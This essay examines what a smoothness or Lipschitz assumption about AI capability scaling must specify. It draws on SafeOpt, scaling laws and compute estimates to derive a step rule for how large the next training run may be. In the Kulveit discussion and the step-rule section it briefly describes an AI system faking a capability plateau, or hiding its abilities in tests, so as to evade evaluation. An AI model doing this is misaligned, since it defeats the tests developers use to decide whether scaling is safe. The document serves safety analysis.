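# What a smoothness assumption about AI capability must specify

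## What a smoothness assumption is and how a safety argument uses it

In AI safety, a smoothness assumption is the claim that a system's capability, or the risk it poses, cannot rise by more than a stated amount for a stated increase in what goes into it. Developers and their critics rely on some version of this claim, often without stating the amounts, whenever they argue about whether tests on today's AI models are a guide to future ones.

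A smoothness assumption is a premise about how much the capabilities of one AI model can differ from those of the next. Developers often need one when they have tested a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and found it short of the level they regard as dangerous, but now want to train a somewhat larger model. They cannot test the larger model before it exists, and their results describe only the model that was tested. They need the assumption to draw conclusions about the larger model from those results.

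*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), lists "approximate continuity" among its core assumptions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under this assumption, general capabilities scale fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps. Developers can therefore prepare safeguards for what the next several increases in scale might plausibly bring, and test as they go, instead of having to guard against an arbitrarily powerful system. OpenAI reasons similarly in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once pictured AGI as a single discontinuous moment, so it initially held back its early language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and tries to make the next one safe by learning from the current one.

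But a developer cannot use words like "fairly smoothly" and "large" to work out how much bigger the next model may be. The calculation requires an input variable, an output measure and a constant that limits how fast the output rises with the input.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Developers raise it by making the model bigger, training on more data, or both. A language model first learns by predicting text, and its *loss* is its average error in those predictions, so a better model has a lower loss. A *task score* is the result on a benchmark or evaluation, such as the share of programming problems solved. A *scaling law* is a curve fitted to the results of training a series of models of different sizes. It relates loss or some other result to model size, data or compute, and developers extend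 it to predict how a bigger training run will turn out. *Post-training* is the training that follows the text-prediction stage. It includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

### Why continuity is too weak

A function is continuous at a point if its output stays within any chosen tolerance of its value there, however small, as long as the input is close enough to that point. The definition puts no lower limit on how close the input may need to be.

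Suppose a task score stays at 5 per cent until the input reaches a certain value, climbs in a straight line to 95 per cent over a stretch of width *w*, and then stays there. This function is continuous for every *w* above zero. But if *w* is a thousandth of the distance between one model and the next, the developer will almost certainly train one model before the climb and the next after it, and will see the score jump from 5 to 95 per cent. Assuming continuity therefore does not rule out a sudden jump between successive models.

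A Lipschitz bound, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, limits the steepness itself. A function *f* satisfies it if, for every pair of inputs *x* and *x′*,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

where *d* is the distance between the two inputs. The constant *L* is the largest change in output allowed per unit of input, and it has units, such as percentage points of score per unit of compute. For the climbing score above, the smallest *L* that works is 90/*w*. Halve the width and *L* doubles. At a true jump, where *w* is zero, no finite *L* will do.

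The two claims also differ in whether test results can contradict them. A developer only ever has results for finitely many models, and a continuous curve can pass through any finite number of points, so no set of results could contradict continuity. Two results are enough to contradict a Lipschitz bound with a named *L* if they differ by more than *L* times the distance between the models, plus an allowance for the measurement error in each result.

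Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for caring about continuity in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. He distinguishes a step function, which jumps from one value to another with nothing in between, from a continuous curve so steep that it looks the same from a distance. Kulveit regards the difference as fundamental, and he traces many disagreements about AI safety to people's intuitions about which of the two AI progress will resemble. If progress is continuous, he argues, there will be intermediate systems, such as ones that are quite general but still bad at planning a catastrophe, or inclined to deceive but not yet good at it. Researchers can study these systems and test their methods on them, so they probably get more than one attempt at making advanced AI safe. In his toy example, a developer trains a large model while constantly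 monitoring its results on a set of deception tests. Assuming continuity, the model does not go from hopeless at deception to lethal in one training step, so the developer can slow down or halt when the curve of test results steepens.

Continuity alone does not guarantee that last part, because training proceeds in discrete steps and a continuous curve can make its whole rise between two of them. Kulveit's developer is safe only if the curve rises by no more than a fixed amount per training step. This is a Lipschitz bound with training steps as the input.

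One of Kulveit's commenters asked what practical difference there is between a discontinuity and a continuous improvement from preschooler level to superintelligence over 24 hours. Kulveit answered that there is a difference, because a system able to improve so fast would probably have had forerunners that already learned quickly, and a developer who controls the training can stop it partway if oversight reacts fast enough. The commenter then described a researcher who tries a radically new algorithm tomorrow, sees it reach preschooler level in a day and superintelligence the next, and gets none of these benefits. Kulveit still thought that a sensible developer would notice and stop. Another reader asked how the developer would notice if a misaligned system had reason to fake a plateau at around human level. One reply was that the two cases become equivalent in practice once the change "gets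 inside your OODA loop", a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

That reply is hard to fault, but Kulveit's point still holds in a narrower form. A developer who sets the pace can survive a steep stretch by taking shorter steps the steeper it gets, but no step is short enough to make a true jump survivable. Safety therefore depends on *L* multiplied by the distance the developer covers before testing again, and someone who asserts only continuity has specified neither number.

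Shah and colleagues come close to conceding this in a footnote, where they write that a sufficiently drastic acceleration relative to the inputs would count as a jump for their purposes. They could tolerate a sudden improvement if it does not take a model from complete inability to reliable performance in one step, is rare enough to handle with reasonable resources, and stays within a narrow capability. Their assumption is much closer to a bound on steepness than to continuity in the textbook sense.

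Part of the confusion comes from the word "continuous". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a critical response to OpenAI's page in a series whose pieces represent only their individual authors' views. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* points out that forecasters usually call progress continuous when a new observation falls on the trend they would have extrapolated from past data. People often take the word to mean slow and gradual, but progress can follow a trend and still cause an upheaval, which is no safer for being predictable. A Lipschitz bound differs from both usages. Exponential growth can stay exactly on trend, yet its rate will exceed any fixed *L* if it continues long enough. An output can also change unpredictably and stay within the bound, provided that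 it never changes too fast.

Steepness also depends on the variable that capability is plotted against. Another of Kulveit's commenters imagined a graph of an AI system's power against the computing power supplied to it. If the system began to improve itself, its power could rise sharply while the supply stayed constant. The graph would show a vertical line, even though the change was continuous in time. A smoothness claim that doesn't specify its input variable is therefore incomplete, and can hide the self-improvement people worry about.

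### The SafeOpt procedure

Outside this debate, engineers have used Lipschitz bounds for safety in problems where they must learn by trial and error and some trials would do damage. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for such problems. One application was spinal cord therapy, using data from rats. The algorithm had to find electrode settings that produce strong muscle activity without trying settings that could be painful or set back recovery.

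The problem has a set of options *x* and an unknown function *f* that gives the value of each option, where high values are good. Every option tried must have a value of at least *h*, the safety threshold. The user supplies a "seed" set of options known to be safe, a Lipschitz constant *L*, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process, which uses the noisy results so far to give an estimate and a range of uncertainty for every option.

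1. For each option, the algorithm computes a lower and an upper limit for its value. It keeps the overlap with earlier ranges, so a range can narrow but never widen.
2. It enlarges the safe set. For an option *x* already in the set, it takes the lower limit and subtracts *L* times the distance to an untried option *x′*. If the result is still at least *h*, then *x′* must be safe too, and joins the set.
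3. It looks within the safe set for options worth trying. Some could turn out to be the best of all. Others could, if their value proved to be near the upper limit, certify new options as safe.
4. From these candidates it tries the one with the widest range of uncertainty, records the noisy result and updates the model for the next round.

In a test on film ratings, for example, the threshold was the average rating, and SafeOpt started with a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* full marks. It recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. By its fourth pick, a standard algorithm with no safety constraint had recommended *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold.

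The safe set grows outward from the seed until the bound certifies no further options. There may be good options outside the set that SafeOpt will never try. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, every option tried is safe and the algorithm eventually comes close to the best option within reach. The proof depends on several assumptions, including the right *L*, which is hard to know in advance. Some successors drop *L* and assess safety from the statistical model alone, including the methods in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) and *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024).

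Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, went the other way and kept *L*, because the statistical model had turned out to be a weak point. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a test function, with a slightly cautious *L* but with a rule of thumb for the range of uncertainty, as existing implementations had. In 2,862 runs the algorithm tried something unsafe. With a range derived from theory, and with correct prior information about the function, the number fell to zero. Since users rarely have that information, Fiedler and colleagues built a simpler version whose safety rests on two numbers only: *L*, and a limit *E* on the error of a single measurement. If an option has just returned the result *y*, another option at distance *d* counts as safe when

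y − E − L · d ≥ h

The guarantee follows because the true value of the tested option is at least *y* − *E*, and moving a distance *d* away can lower the value by at most *L* · *d*. If *L* and *E* are correct, the guarantee is certain.

### The step rule

To apply this to a series of AI models, let the "option" be the amount of input that goes into a model, and reverse the inequality, because here high outputs are the bad ones. Let *x₀* be the input of the model the developer has tested, and *y₀* its measured output, such as its score on a test of hacking ability. Let *e* be the most that the measurement might understate the true output, *T* the output level regarded as dangerous, and *Δ* the increase in input planned for the next model.

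The true output of the tested model is at most *y₀* + *e*. By the Lipschitz bound, an increase of *Δ* adds at most *L* · *Δ*. So for the next model

f(x₀ + Δ) ≤ y₀ + e + L · Δ

The developer wants the right-hand side to be no higher than *T*, and solving for *Δ* gives the step rule:

**Δ ≤ (T − y₀ − e) / L**

The numerator is the margin left below the danger level after allowing for measurement error. Dividing it by *L* gives the permitted step along the input. After training the larger model, the developer tests again, replaces *y₀* with the new result and computes a new step. The steps get shorter as the measured output nears *T*, and the permitted step is zero when *y₀* + *e* reaches *T*. If a system hides its ability in tests, like the one with the faked plateau, the true error is far larger than the *e* the developer assumed, so the rule can permit too large a step even when *L* is correct.

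Applying SafeOpt's rule to AI models loses some of what made SafeOpt safe. In the rat data, *f* is one fixed function, but a developer usually changes the training data and methods between models, and may in effect be moving to a different function. OpenAI acknowledges this when it describes insights from earlier models or different training methods as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. The rule also needs a seed, a first model that somebody has shown to be safe by other means, because the rule only limits change from that point.

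The step rule does not make the danger level less dangerous, and smooth progress reaches that level too. In an exchange quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* (FOOM is slang for explosive self-improvement), one side held that arbitrarily gradual progress would still bring huge problems, because the problems change in kind once AI systems become able to take over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that if AI capability grows faster than the capacity to control it, the gap between them widens without any jump. A widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate. The step rule gives a developer a warning while there is still room to stop, but somebody then has to act on it.

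### Plausible and useful

Anyone can write down a Lipschitz bound, and for each choice of input, output and constant there are two things to check.

The bound has to be *plausible*, meaning that evidence supports it. Past models should have stayed within it over a range of inputs comparable to the planned step, and there should be some reason to expect the next model to do the same.

A smoothness assumption also has to be *useful*, which requires three things. First, the developer must be able to control the input in advance, since a limit on a quantity they can only work out after training comes too late to prevent anything. Second, the output must track harm. If it is unrelated to what a model could do to people, even a tight bound on it won't help the developer judge the danger, and there is no sensible way to set *T*. Third, the permitted step must be large enough to be practical. A developer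 who may add only a little compute before the next full round of tests will either stop developing or, more likely, abandon the rule.

The tradeoff between plausibility and usefulness is most direct in the choice of *L*. Raising *L* makes the bound more plausible, because fewer possible curves would break it, but shortens the permitted step in inverse proportion. With a large enough *L*, the bound is almost certain to hold, but the developer can take only very small steps. Shah and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in terms of cost, noting that less predictable improvements require wider safety margins and that, in the extreme case, adequate protection becomes economically infeasible.

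## Everything the bound has to state

The step rule needs a value for *L*, and that value depends on several other choices. Here is a complete smoothness assumption, with invented numbers. For models of one architecture, trained on one mix of data and tested with one set of tools and prompts, each tenfold increase in training compute between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP raises the score on a particular hacking test by at most 20 percentage points, with a probability of 95 per cent. It has seven entries:

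1. the input and its scale (training compute, in factors of ten)
2. the output and its scale (the score on the hacking test, in percentage points)
3. the constant, with its units (20 percentage points per tenfold increase)
4. the range over which the bound holds (10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP)
5. the direction (only rises count)
6. whatever has to stay the same from one model to the next (architecture, data, tools and prompts)
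7. the certainty (95 per cent)

### A bound without a number

No set of test results can disprove a claim that capability is continuous, or that it satisfies a Lipschitz bound with an unspecified constant *L*. For any finite set of models with distinct inputs, we can calculate a slope for each pair by dividing the difference in output by the distance between the inputs. If *L* equals the largest of these slopes, every model in the set satisfies the bound. A developer could therefore truthfully call capability "Lipschitz in compute" even if its models' scores rose from 5 to 95 per cent in one step.

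Suppose that models trained with 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP score 10, 18 and 45 per cent. The steepest rise is 27 points per tenfold increase in compute, so that is the smallest *L* that fits. The developer then doubles the compute, which is about 0.3 on a log₁₀ scale. If *L* is 27, the score should rise by no more than about 8 points. If it rises by 30, the new slope is 100, and a developer who didn't commit to 27 beforehand can claim that *L* was always 100.

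Allowing for measurement error lowers these figures somewhat. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) gives a formula for noisy data that subtracts twice the maximum output error from each output difference and adds twice the maximum input error to each input distance, then takes the largest slope. With errors of up to 3 points per score and none in the compute, the first three models require an *L* of only 21, but the fourth still requires 80.

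These calculations yield the smallest *L* compatible with the models so far, which is a lower limit on the true constant. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, explains that data cannot supply an upper limit because the true constant is the steepest slope anywhere, which may lie where nobody has sampled. Keslin proves that a statistical lower limit approaches the true constant as samples accumulate, and suggests using it as an estimate. But the proof assumes that samples are drawn at random from the whole range of inputs, and a developer has none above the largest model trained so far, where the next model will be. *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions* (2012) similarly warns that further data may invalidate a constant chosen from existing data alone.

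Estimating *L* is also circular, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, because it takes trials that already have to be safe. Their algorithm avoids this by taking *L* and the error limit *E* from the user. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that users know neither number, and that *L* is about as hard to estimate as the quantity it replaced. So whoever states a bound has to commit to a number that the data do not fully determine.

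### Units and logarithms

The number also depends heavily on the scale of the input. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted a scaling law that later work has revised but that is still convenient for the arithmetic. With training compute *C*, spent as efficiently as possible,

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where *C₀* is about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The unit of loss is the nat, a measure of information, per token (a word or piece of a word). Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. The slope in raw FLOP is 0.05 × loss / *C*, ignoring the sign. To get the slope per tenfold increase, multiply the loss by 0.05 and by the natural logarithm of 10, which comes to 0.115 × loss.

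| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss (nats per token) | Slope per tenfold increase | Slope per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.64 | 0.30 | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 10²³ | 1.87 | 0.22 | 9.3 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 1.32 | 0.15 | 6.6 × 10⁻²⁸ |

Between the top and bottom rows, the slope per tenfold increase halves. The slope per FLOP shrinks by a factor of two million, because *C* is a million times larger and the loss has halved.

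No single constant per FLOP works at both 10²⁰ and 10²⁶ FLOP. If *L* is 1.3 × 10⁻²¹, the bound holds at 10²⁰ FLOP, but at 10²⁶ it allows a 10% increase in compute to change the loss by up to 13,000 nats, when the entire loss is 1.3 nats. If *L* is 6.6 × 10⁻²⁸, the bound allows a change of less than a millionth of a nat between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, where the formula gives a change of 0.29 nats. On a logarithmic scale, a constant of 0.31 nats per tenfold increase in compute works across the whole range and is at most about twice as large as necessary.

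The distance *d* in the bound specifies how differences in compute are measured. A developer who counts in tenfold increases sets *d* to the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the two compute figures, and the step rule then gives the permitted increase as a multiple of the starting compute. A permitted step of 0.3 means about twice the compute, whatever the starting point. This is a substantive assumption about AI, because the logarithmic bound allows no more change between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP than between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP. Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ adds 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about eight times the combined compute of a series of models spaced at tenfold intervals from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶.

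The bound also has to state the scale of the output. If the developer also takes the logarithm of the loss, the formula becomes a straight line with the same slope everywhere. When a test score rises from 98 to 99.8 per cent, it gains less than 2 percentage points, but the failure rate falls to a tenth of what it was. The change is therefore small under a bound in percentage points but large under a bound on the logarithm of the failure rate.

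### Where the bound holds

Kaplan and colleagues did not expect their formula to hold at 10²⁶ FLOP, so the bottom row of the table describes only the formula, not an actual model. The formula conflicts with another of their results. They estimated that efficient training needs only slowly growing amounts of data as compute increases. Their separate law for the effect of data implies that loss would then fall only as compute to the power −0.03, slower than the −0.05 in the main formula. The two curves cross near 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and Kaplan and colleagues expected the formula to fail there or earlier.

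They also expected loss to level off eventually, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Many later fits include a floor, a level of loss that no amount of compute can remove. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a scaling law with such a floor and recommends treating the law as a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the floor can easily make the fitted exponent less than half its proper value.

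Even with a floor, one exponent may not be enough. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits a single curve to the training results and gets an exponent of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one. A curve with two regimes fits the same results better, with an exponent of about 0.115 for small models and 0.032 for large ones. The familiar 0.05 may be an average of these two exponents.

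A developer can respond by letting *L* vary by region. This is weaker than a single constant, but the step rule still works if the developer uses the largest *L* of any region the step will cross. (A fixed constant per tenfold increase is already a bound of this kind in raw FLOP, with *L* proportional to 1/*C*.) But the step crosses a region with no models in it yet, and someone has to supply an *L* for it too.

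A developer who relies on a limit on how fast loss can improve needs to worry about the curve getting steeper outside the range. If loss levels off early, that failure isn't dangerous, because the limit still holds.

### Direction, fixed conditions and certainty

For safety, a developer needs only a limit on how fast danger can rise. The usual Lipschitz bound restricts falls equally, so a new safeguard that suddenly made a model much less dangerous would break it. Fiedler and colleagues use only half of the bound in their proof, the half that limits how much worse an untried option can be than one already tested. For a developer who always moves to larger inputs, the corresponding claim is

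f(x′) − f(x) ≤ L · (x′ − x) whenever x′ > x

This allows falls of any size, and the step rule follows from it as before. If the output is loss, the inequality has to point the other way, because lower loss means a more capable model.

The conditions that have to stay fixed depend on the output. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape had little effect on loss, even when they changed the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40. A bound on loss can therefore leave the shape open, but it has to specify the vocabulary and how text is divided into tokens, because the value of *C₀* depends on both.

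Task scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools or extra training. Shah and colleagues note that many academic studies vary only the model's scale and keep the tools around it fixed, and that including improvements in tools and post-training might reveal larger jumps. They are particularly concerned about outsiders discovering a technique and applying it to a model already on the market, because many users would suddenly gain abilities that no safety test had covered. The output would then rise with no change in training compute, which violates the bound for any finite *L*. Whoever states the bound must either hold elicitation fixed, and accept that the claim does not cover better techniques, or count elicitation as part of the input.

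A certainty of "95 per cent" can mean several things. In SafeOpt, the algorithm from the previous section, the function is fixed and the probability comes from noise in the measurements. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) uses a bound that may fail on some inputs, and gives the probability of drawing one of them. A forecaster may also mean that they are 95 per cent confident the bound holds everywhere.

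The difference matters to a developer who takes many steps. If each step has an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking the bound, the chance of at least one break in ten steps is about 40 per cent. If the 5 per cent is instead the forecaster's doubt about the bound as a whole, it stays at 5 per cent however many steps the developer takes.

A stated probability also depends on the assumptions behind it. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with a 99 per cent safety guarantee, but deliberately gave it too low a value for one measure of the function's complexity. It tried something unsafe in 1,338 runs, or 13 per cent.

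### Google DeepMind's assumption

Shah and colleagues' "approximate continuity" assumption is one of the more careful published statements of smoothness, but it specifies some of the seven entries more fully than others.

| Entry | What the assumption provides | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Computation, research and development (R&D) effort, and data | A scale for each, and a way to combine them |
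| Output | "General AI capabilities" | A measure |
| Constant | Three conditions on jumps | A number |
| Range | The current paradigm, over "the next several scales" | The size of a scale |
| Direction | Sudden improvements only | Nothing |
| Fixed conditions | The broad paradigm of learning and search at large scale | Training technique and elicitation |
| Certainty | A verdict that the evidence is "relatively robust" | A probability |

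They deliberately leave calendar time out of the inputs. They think AI systems may come to automate AI research, in which case capabilities could leap within a short time. The assumption could still hold, because research effort would have leapt as well. Leaving out calendar time makes the assumption easier to believe, but it no longer guarantees time to react. They respond that AI systems would have to speed up safety work too.

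They require that jumps be not too large, not too frequent and not too general, but they give no constant. They come nearest to a number in their review of benchmark studies, where they find that performance almost never goes from chance to above 90 per cent in one iteration of scaling. On a test with four options per question, chance is 25 per cent, so such a jump is at least 65 points. They do not define "iteration". If it means ten times the compute, ruling out such a jump corresponds to an *L* of 65 points per tenfold increase. If it means a doubling, the corresponding *L* is about 216, more than three times as large.

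Leaving these entries open has advantages for them. They use the assumption to decide which risks to work on now and which to defer, and for this they only need to expect signs of a new danger to appear before the danger does. A vaguer output also lets them include abilities that nobody has built a test for yet. And they can keep the assumption while acknowledging exceptions, including a few dramatic jumps on single tasks and the possibility of a new training technique with its own scaling law.

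A developer who accepts the assumption could double the compute for the next model or multiply it by a hundred, and neither choice would contradict the assumption. The assumption is therefore reasonable support for a research agenda, but not for a decision about a particular training run.

### Bounds that allow jumps

The three conditions can be made precise, and each then supports a weaker conclusion than a full Lipschitz bound would.

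If jumps are *not too large*, there is some size *J* that no jump exceeds. Suppose at most one jump can occur within a step, and that the bound holds otherwise. The developer subtracts *J* from the margin:

Δ ≤ (T − y₀ − e − J) / L

With a danger level of 50 points, a measured score of 20, a possible error of 5 and an *L* of 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, the rule without jumps permits a step of 1.25, or about 18 times the compute. One possible jump of 15 points reduces the step to 0.5, or about 3 times the compute. If the jump could be 25 points, no step is safe.

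A developer can also allow for steep stretches without allowing jumps. Fiedler and colleagues observe that their proof still works if *L* · *d* is replaced by any continuous, strictly increasing function of the distance that starts at zero. One such function is 20 points times the square root of the distance, measured in tenfold increases in compute. With 5 points of margin left, this function permits only about 1.15 times the compute, compared with 1.8 times under the ordinary bound of 20 points per tenfold increase.

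If the assumption is only that jumps are not too frequent, the developer learns nothing definite about any single test, because one jump can cover the whole scale. The same problem arises for algorithms that learn good settings by trial and error when a tiny change in a setting can make the result jump. *Learning-to-learn non-convex piecewise-Lipschitz functions* (2021) reports that if the jumps can fall anywhere, no learning method can in general guarantee results that approach those of the best fixed setting, but that a guarantee becomes possible if the jumps are not too concentrated.

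*Dispersion for Data-Driven Algorithm Design, Online Learning, and Private Optimization* (2017) gives the exact condition. Each function in a collection must satisfy a Lipschitz bound except at its jumps, and at most *k* of the functions can have a jump within distance *w* of any point. For AI, the functions could be a developer's test scores, each plotted against compute. If there are 40 tests scored from 0 to 100, and at most two of them can jump within one step, those two tests can add at most 200 points in total. That is 5 points on the average of all 40, so the average rises by at most *L* · Δ + 5.

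This comes close to what Shah and colleagues mean by *not too general*. They argue that a spike in one narrow ability will probably do limited harm, because the model's other abilities will limit what it can do in real tasks. That is plausible while the other abilities are weak, but once they are strong, weakness in the narrow ability may be the only remaining limit. A jump in that ability could then make an attack possible while barely changing the average. A developer worried about hacking needs a bound on the hacking test itself.

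## Choosing the input: parameters, training compute and training steps

The input variable determines which models count as close. If two models have the same input, the distance between them is zero, so the Lipschitz bound requires their outputs to be equal, however large *L* is. Anything that makes a model more capable without changing the input therefore breaks the bound, unless the bound covers only models with that factor held fixed.

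Developers can directly count three inputs: a model's parameters, its training compute and its training steps. Models with the same amount of any one of these inputs sometimes differ in capability.

### Parameters

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The developer chooses how many to use when designing the model, so it knows this input exactly before training starts. Outsiders can count the parameters if the developer has released them, but otherwise they have to guess. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, Nesov guessed that the largest flagship models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, probably had several trillion each.

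The number of parameters says little without the amount of training data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind compared two language models that had taken similar amounts of compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and had trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests with a quarter of the parameters. A common approximation for such models is

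training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

which gives about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla.

If a bound on parameters doesn't specify the amount of training data, a developer could keep a model at 70 billion parameters, train it on ten times as much text and raise its scores with no change in the input the bound measures. The bound therefore has to fix the ratio of tokens to parameters. But with that ratio fixed, the parameter count gives the developer no information that compute doesn't. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, compute is about 120 times the square of the parameter count, so ten times the parameters takes a hundred times the compute. An *L* of 20 points per tenfold increase in compute becomes 40 points per tenfold increase in parameters, and the two bounds permit the same models.

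The parameter count is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. Many of their layers contain separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used for a given token. Compute depends on the active count. The forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* gives 37 billion active parameters for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, with 15 trillion training tokens and about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Putting the active count into the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

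Suppose a developer replaces an ordinary model of 37 billion parameters with a mixture-of-experts model that has 37 billion active parameters out of 1.2 trillion, or about one in 32. If the new model is better, it breaks a bound on active parameters for any *L*, because the active count has not changed. The total count has grown by 1.5 on a log₁₀ scale, so a bound of 40 points per tenfold increase would allow the score to rise by 60 points. That is probably far more than the model would gain, so a bound on the total count may well hold, but only because it is so loose. The same post estimates that DeepSeek-R1 and another Chinese model, Kimi K2, gain about as much from being sparser than OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as they would from twice the compute, which is worth at most 6 points under a bound of 20 points per tenfold increase in compute.

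### Training compute

Training compute combines model size and data in one number. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes the practical advantages of this measure. Compute is objective, developers can estimate it before training, and others can verify it afterwards. The compute needed to train a cutting-edge model costs millions of dollars, so a rule based on compute can target the most powerful models without burdening small companies and academics.

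President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a compute threshold, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes one. California's legislature passed a bill with a threshold, but the governor vetoed it. The article recommends treating any such threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, because compute is an imprecise indicator of how harmful a model may be.

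A legal threshold can work with a looser relationship between compute and capability than a smoothness assumption needs. It only has to separate the models that deserve a closer look from those that probably don't, and regulators can move it when technology changes. A Lipschitz bound, by contrast, has to limit how much more capable each model can be than the one before it.

Developers and regulators have not agreed on which compute to count. According to the article, estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, which leaves out test runs and fine-tuning, a form of post-training. The AI Act counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large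 model that writes training text for it. If only the final pre-training run counts, a developer could use this method to improve a small model without increasing its input.

Developers can choose a convention and apply it to their own records, but outsiders usually have to work from estimates with wide ranges. Epoch AI puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4o between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is lower and a 10 per cent chance that it is higher. The range covers 0.7 on a log₁₀ scale, so with an *L* of 20 points per tenfold increase, this uncertainty alone corresponds to 14 points of score.

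Some estimates of training compute are no use for testing a smoothness assumption. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 as speculative, and it worked out the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the model's benchmark scores. Working backward from scores is a reasonable way to fill a gap in a table, but it means Claude 3.5 Sonnet will fall on the trend when someone plots scores against compute.

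Public estimates of training compute seem to be scarce for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers, but outsiders cannot infer from a company's capacity how much compute went into any one model. Epoch AI's counts of notable models above a given level of compute can include only those whose compute it can estimate. An outsider who checks a bound against such data may be missing the models that would violate it.

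### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT than for the last. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the exact figures are uncertain. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

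Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI concentrated on post-training. Until about September 2024, most large language models used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Researchers then found techniques for "reasoning models" that made extra post-training much more productive. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI says that a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training can match one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind. The saving varies by benchmark, and Epoch AI had limited data for estimating it.

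No constant can make a bound on compute hold in every case. Suppose GPT-5 used half the compute of GPT-4.5 and scored 15 points higher on some test. (Both numbers are invented.) The distance between the models is 0.3, so an *L* of 50 points per tenfold increase in compute would still fit this pair. But if GPT-5's training method were used with as much compute as GPT-4.5, the resulting model would score at least 15 points more than GPT-4.5 at a distance of zero, unless the extra compute made it worse. The bound would then require 15 ≤ *L* · 0, which is false for every finite *L*. OpenAI did not train this larger model, and Epoch AI thinks doing so would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments, but a developer with a looser schedule could have trained it.

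The one-sided bound, which limits only the rises in score that come with more input, fails in the same way. It doesn't limit the change in score from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which used less compute. If a developer trains a model by GPT-5's method with slightly more compute than GPT-4.5 used, the bound allows almost no rise over GPT-4.5's score, but the score goes up by 15 points or more.

A developer could respond by allowing for a jump. If a new technique cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten, a model that uses it performs like an older model trained with ten times the compute. At 20 points per tenfold increase, it is 20 points better than an older model trained with the same compute. In the earlier example, the step rule permitted 18 times the compute, but subtracting a possible 20-point jump from the margin reduces that to 1.8 times. The developer would also have to choose the 20 points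 before anyone had invented the technique, and could not get that number from records of training compute.

Alternatively, one can hold the training method fixed, and there is some evidence that compute then works well as the input. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post, fits a relationship between pre-training compute and benchmark performance using eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months of 2024, so the methods probably improved little between them. GPT-4.5, which used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, falls on or slightly above this trend.

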